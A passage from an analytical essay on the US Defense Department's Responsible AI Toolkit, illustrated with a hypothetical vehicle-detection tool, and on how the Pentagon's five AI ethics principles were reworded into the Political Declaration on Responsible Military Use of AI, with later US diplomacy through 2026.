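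For the *traceable* principle, the team asks where the data came from, who labelled it and which version of the model produced which test results. The vendor's records cover 70% of the training images, and the vendor calls the rest proprietary. The team makes audit access a condition of the contract and will look for another supplier if the vendor refuses.

*Responsible.* The CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation* requires teams to decide when a system's decisions need human approval. The Army team plans to have an analyst check every flag, but in a trial the analysts catch only 60 of 100 planted false flags. The team then requires a second source to support each flag before it reaches the strike planners, and names the officer accountable for enforcing this rule.

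*Governable.* The team must show that it can stop the tool or return to an earlier version, which operators do in five minutes. DoD illustrates this principle with a similar object-detection project, which can use software that recognises images unlike those in the training data. In the team's test, such software gives a warning on 92% of snow images. The team sets the tool to stop flagging whenever a warning appears, but keeps the ban on using it in snow because the software misses the other 8%.

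The Toolkit did not specify the 10% and 5% limits that the team chose. The CDAO asks only whether it is better to minimise one type of error than another, and the answer depends on the mission. In a town with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, this tool would flag about 9 vehicles correctly and 130 wrongly. An analyst searching for a hidden missile launcher might accept that many false alarms, but an officer choosing targets should not. DoD leaves such limits to projects because they have the expertise, and it promised benchmarks for common uses in later versions. That is a good reason, but the team that wants to field a system also sets its pass mark, and could do so after seeing the results.

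The risk scores leave even more room for judgment. Suppose the team rates a mistaken strike on civilians as likely and extreme, for a score of 12. With the new restrictions, it considers such a strike very unlikely, so the score falls to 4, under the CDAO's illustrative limit of 6. But "very unlikely" covers both a 15% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, so both get the same score. The CDAO's other illustrative condition, no risk of harm to people, would flag the 15% chance, but no tool that helps plan strikes could meet it. For rare disasters, a team would do better to estimate the probability directly.

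### Whether teams have to use it

DoD does not require projects to use the Toolkit, which it describes as "currently a voluntary document and process" without legal or policy authority of its own. The strongest outside incentive to use it comes from Directive 3000.09, which since its 2023 revision has required the projects it covers to show that they plan to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway. A completed assessment could help them do so. Johnson and Hanna hoped that this requirement would be a "pathfinder" for similar ones in other policies. The invented vehicle tool would probably fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon.

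There is little evidence that the Toolkit changes projects. The CDAO has promoted it. Robinson and Hanna (2023) built a training exercise around it, in which participants checked whether their budget and plan covered Responsible AI. The CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment for organisations, includes a question about whether they use the Toolkit effectively. But there is no public evidence of how many teams have completed the assessment, or that any team redesigned or dropped a system because of it. The web application cannot provide this evidence because the CDAO designed it not to store answers. Teams keep their own files, which protects sensitive information but means that the CDAO learns only what teams choose to send it.

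The CDAO's *Responsible AI* nevertheless asserts that DoD develops and deploys AI only if it is "aligned with DoD's AI Ethical Principles". A voluntary questionnaire cannot support that claim, and GAO's finding that requirements were missing gives reason to doubt it.

### Later versions and foreign users

On 11 December 2024, the CDAO released a version of the toolkit for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to help put into practice a DoD memorandum on the risks of such systems. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), this version keeps the structure of the original and adds 33 tools. It also has a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI suits its task. The guide is probably the most useful addition, since a team can most easily choose a simpler technology before it has spent money on a chatbot.

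From 2025 the CDAO put more emphasis on speed and on assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system works. Johnson (2025), in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, presented the programme under the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". The 2024 slides had shown a "GATE" filter that displayed only the most essential questions. In the 2025 slides, the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" does this. A short list makes sense for a small team, but the new name emphasises speed, even though the questions are meant to give teams reasons to pause.

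The CDAO kept the Toolkit after Hegseth's January 2026 strategy but renamed it. In February 2026 the CDAO still offered the *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit* as help with "potential risks and ethical considerations". By August it had renamed the Toolkit the *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit* and mentioned only "potential risks" on the page, although it still promised alignment with the AI Ethical Principles. The Toolkit remains a self-evaluation, available at two of DoD's security levels for cloud computing. Neither level covers classified data, which is consistent with the Marine Corps respondent's complaint to GAO. Johnson and Hanna had listed classified versions among their plans in 2024.

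The CDAO also edited the questions in a later, undated web version, the *RAI Toolkit*. In the Ideation stage, it changed "Design to Reduce Ethical/Risk Burdens" to "Design to Reduce Risk". It removed a prompt to consider human and civil rights and a question about how a team will monitor and measure its consistency with the principles. It added questions about data privacy and about the security approval a system needs before it can operate, and replaced references to its own risk guide with the Joint Staff's general manual on risk. The questions on development and buying hardly changed. The new text keeps most of the original safeguards but gives teams less help connecting them to the principles.

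US officials offered the Toolkit to other countries. Johnson and Hanna reported in February 2024 that the CDAO had made a version for NATO and was developing a collaboration with South Korea. They wanted allies to have a common way of showing that their systems were safe to use together. South Korea and many NATO members have endorsed the Declaration, so some endorsing states had access to an American model for carrying it out. But the slides present the Toolkit as an aid to working with allies and do not mention the Declaration. It is unclear whether American diplomats recommended the Toolkit at the endorsing states' meetings.

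## How the Pentagon's wording became the Political Declaration

DoD wrote its five principles for its own staff. On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, the State Department published a twelve-point declaration that proposed much the same practices to other countries. No other country publicly endorsed that version. American officials then revised it with allies and issued a new text in November 2023 with ten measures, lettered A to J.

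Analysts outside government trace the first version of the Declaration to earlier policy documents. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an American Society of International Law note, describes it as "internationalizing" texts by DoD and NATO. Michael Depp wrote in CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that it essentially restated principles from US policy documents. The best evidence on the individual measures is a clause-by-clause commentary by Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, while Jenks, who advises the Army's top lawyer on the law of war, did not. They explicitly trace only measure D to one of the 2020 principles, so most of the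 links below are inferred from similar wording.

| Measure, November 2023 | Closest Pentagon source | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| A. Armed forces should adopt and implement "these principles" | DoD's adoption of its own principles in 2020 | Inferred from the parallel |
| B. States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful | DoD's rules on the law of war | Steene and Jenks cite them as an example |
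| C. Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications" | The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 | Steene and Jenks cite them as an example |
| D. States should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" | Equitable: "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | Steene and Jenks confirm it |
| E. Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" | Responsible: "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Inferred from wording |
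| F. Methods, data sources and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" | Traceable: auditable records and "relevant personnel" | Inferred from wording |
| G. People who use AI or approve its use should have the training to judge it | Traceable (understanding) and responsible (judgment) | Inferred, more loosely |
| H. AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and a design that fits them | Reliable, with part of governable | Inferred from nearly identical wording |
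| I. "Safety, security, and effectiveness" should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" | Reliable: the same three qualities | Inferred from nearly identical wording |
| J. States should have "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as deactivation | Governable: the ability to "disengage or deactivate" | Inferred from wording |

### What the rewording changed

The most general change is from "will" to "should". Esper could commit DoD to the principles, but the United States cannot commit another country's army. The Declaration does use "will" in a list after the measures, where endorsing states promise to implement them and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. This promise is political, and each state decides what information is appropriate.

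The Political Declaration follows the reliable principle most closely. Measures H and I repeat its main phrases, making it stricter by adding the word "rigorous" but not bringing back "robustness". The Declaration also asks states to ensure that self-learning systems have not lost critical safety features, a danger that the DIB had discussed in 2019 but DoD had left out of its principles.

The revision changed one adjective in the equitable principle, replacing DoD's "deliberate steps" in the February version with "proactive steps", a phrase from the principles for military AI that NATO adopted in October 2021. The practical difference is slight, although "proactive" suggests looking for bias before it does harm. The change matters more as a sign that NATO's text influenced the revision. Steene and Jenks also explain that the measure covers only unintended bias because an army short of air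 defence officers or linguists may want its promotion software to favour them.

The clearest weakening is in the governable principle. DoD promised in 2020 that it would be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that showed unintended behaviour, and in February 2023 the State Department asked other states to build in the same ability. Under measure J, deactivation is only one example of a suitable safeguard. NATO had already treated it as an example in 2021, so the drafters probably borrowed this wording too. Steene and Jenks defend the flexibility because the measure covers all military AI, much of which is not weaponry, and because safeguards should match the harm a failure could do. That is a good reason not to require deactivation for payroll software, but the drafters could have kept the requirement for weapons alone. Under the current wording, a state could field an armed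 drone that it cannot recall and argue that limiting the drone's flight area is a sufficient safeguard.

Measure F narrows who can check a system. In February the State Department had asked for "auditable" methods and data without specifying an auditor. The November text specifies a state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks confirm that nobody outside the defence establishment need be able to audit anything. This partly restores DoD's wording, since the 2020 principle had also referred to "relevant personnel". But under the Declaration an endorsing state owes no access to its parliament, to other endorsing states, or to national auditors such as GAO, which found the gaps in DoD's own programme.

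The traceable principle also requires personnel to understand the technology, and this became a training requirement in measure G. In November the drafters added that the training should also reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. This improves on the 2020 principle, since an analyst can know how a model works and still approve everything it flags.

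The Pentagon's "responsible" principle is the hardest to trace in the Declaration. Its word "care" reappears in measure E and "judgment" in measure G. The rest of the principle, that people remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, appears only in the introduction, where states agree that military use of AI must be "accountable" and take place within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The ten measures do not include deciding who is accountable when a system picks out the wrong person to attack.

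Measures B and C have no counterpart among the five principles. DoD had treated the law of war as a separate obligation that already bound its forces, but measure B includes legal compliance in the list. Besides legal reviews, Steene and Jenks suggest training in the law and procedures for reporting violations, and cite DoD's own directive on the subject. In November the drafters added that states should consider how AI could help protect civilians.

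Measure C resembles Directive 3000.09, which DoD issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the United States launched the Declaration in The Hague. Under the directive, senior officials review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. Measure C is broader, because "high-consequence applications" could include software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. It is also looser, because it leaves "high-consequence" undefined and calls for oversight rather than approval. A government might satisfy it by briefing a minister occasionally.

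### From twelve points to ten

The drafters removed two points from the February list, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced. They moved a promise of continued discussions to the commitments at the end and deleted the point on nuclear weapons.

The November version also gave states more discretion under the points that stayed. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in three of the ten surviving points in February and in six of the ten measures in November. For example, "effective steps" to ensure lawful use became "appropriate steps". Senior officials no longer have to oversee "all" high-consequence AI. The February introduction to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) applied the measures "across the life cycle" of a system,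 whereas the November introduction applies them "at relevant stages". But the November introduction is firmer about the law. It requires all military use of AI to comply with international law, while the February one mentioned only armed conflict.

Two other deletions have attracted less notice. The February version called for states to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for their armed forces, as DoD had done. Measure A of the November version calls only for them to adopt the Declaration's principles. This makes it easier for a country without an AI policy to endorse the text, but leaves its citizens without a national document to hold it to. The February version also called for discussion of how to apply the practices to exports of military AI. The November version does not mention exports, although a country that buys a targeting system may well understand it less than the country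 that built it.

The drafters also cut "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's long-standing phrase, from the measure on care. Steene and Jenks do not explain why. A likely reason is that the phrase was disputed in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where the United States preferred "judgment" and many other states wanted "meaningful human control". The chair of those talks later won broad support for a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). No such compromise existed in 2023, and leaving the phrase out allowed both camps to endorse the Declaration. The phrase was vague, as critics of the 2020 principles had complained, but it was the only part of the list that required people to exercise judgment. Measure G calls only for training that makes them capable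 of it.

### The nuclear sentence

The deleted point asked states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* took this to mean keeping AI out of the use of nuclear weapons altogether. The wording was less strict and would have allowed AI to help interpret warning data, provided that humans stayed involved and in control.

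This sentence did not come from the Pentagon's AI principles. The United States, Britain and France had made nearly the same commitment in 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the working paper among the few efforts to address AI in nuclear forces (SIPRI, 2025).

There appears to be no official explanation for the deletion. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* reported in November 2023 that the United States was still asking other countries to agree to human control of nuclear weapons, so American officials may have decided to pursue the matter separately. They may also have wanted to attract endorsements. Most endorsing states have no nuclear weapons, and some, such as Austria, campaign to abolish them. Those states had nothing to promise and may have disliked a text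 that treated the use of such weapons as an ordinary sovereign decision. In March 2024, Depp urged the United States to seek consensus on the point again.

That September, the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit on military AI, in Seoul, repeated the sentence almost exactly, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a statement on AI risks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises. This commitment included China but was narrower, because it covered only the decision itself and left out the actions "informing" it, such as judging whether a radar signal is a missile.

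In late 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than either text. United Nations records show that it demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states eliminate the weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States voted against the resolution in committee, where it passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. A government could accept the 2023 sentence and still reject UN demands about its whole command system, so the American vote does not show that Washington wants machines to launch nuclear weapons.

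### How the Declaration won support

DoD had been discussing AI with friendly armed forces since September 2020, when the JAIC convened the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum that began with 13 countries. Members could compare their principles there, but it is unclear how much the forum contributed to the Declaration.

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the February 2023 summit in The Hague, where 57 governments, including China's, agreed to a separate and more general "call to action". The Declaration was an American text, and it still had no announced supporters when the American Society of International Law published its note that October. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the revised version. The number reached 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by March 2024.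 More than half were European, but the supporters also included Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. China and Russia did not endorse it. The rapid growth after months without announced support suggests that the revisions helped, though American diplomats also had more time to persuade other governments.

The State Department held the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. It drew 161 participants from 60 countries, including some that had not endorsed the text. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

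### Toothlessness and the case for a treaty

Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* criticized the original version, and the November revision did little to address that criticism. The Declaration has no inspections, fixed reports or penalties for states that ignore it, and much of its wording lets a government judge its own conduct.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons also objected to the February text. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 prohibiting autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with international humanitarian law. A treaty would create obligations that other states could invoke and that a new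 government could not drop as easily as a political pledge. A clear majority of states in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons favoured a treaty, but the group works by consensus and the United States was among the opponents.

Steene and Jenks reply that the Declaration is "an important first step, but still only a first step", with regular meetings to help states put it into practice. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, also calls it a crucial step towards international standards. The Declaration has the advantage of a broader scope than the UN talks, which concern autonomous weapons. It also covers intelligence analysis, promotion software and tools that advise commanders, where AI can do serious harm without firing a weapon.

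The charge that the Declaration would undermine a treaty looks weak in retrospect. Austria chaired work under the Declaration while sponsoring the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. France and Germany, which had both endorsed the Declaration, joined 40 other states in September 2025 in saying they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, Bruun and colleagues report. The charge that the Declaration is toothless is stronger. A voluntary text can shape behaviour if governments keep meeting, comparing their practices and embarrassing those that fall behind, but a country must be willing to organise the work.

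### American conduct since 2025

There is little sign that the United States still wants that role. It does not appear to have withdrawn from the Declaration, and Guterres listed the text as a US-led initiative in his June 2025 report on military AI. But American diplomats did not promote it that autumn, when they had an obvious occasion to do so.

The United States voted against a General Assembly resolution to hold three days of informal talks on military AI, though it had supported a similar resolution in 2024. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting against. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation rejected all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It said that DoD was the first military to adopt ethical principles for AI and welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The Declaration is that kind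 of engagement, but the delegation did not mention it. The United States also switched from yes to no on the annual resolution about autonomous weapons, a shift that Bruun and colleagues attribute partly to the change of administration.

Spain hosted the third summit on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the final document, "Pathways to Action", by the end of the month, but the United States and China had not. The United States had backed the documents from both earlier summits. Opposition to the UN cannot explain the change, because the summit was held outside the UN system. The document also left out human control of nuclear weapons, so that cannot have been the American objection. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some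 countries hesitant about joint agreements. In June the United States stayed away from the UN talks it had voted against, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

The administration still accepts some forms of cooperation. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute said that the United States had helped to fund the institute's new centre on AI and security (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An understanding with China could matter more than another endorsement from an ally, because China never joined the Declaration.
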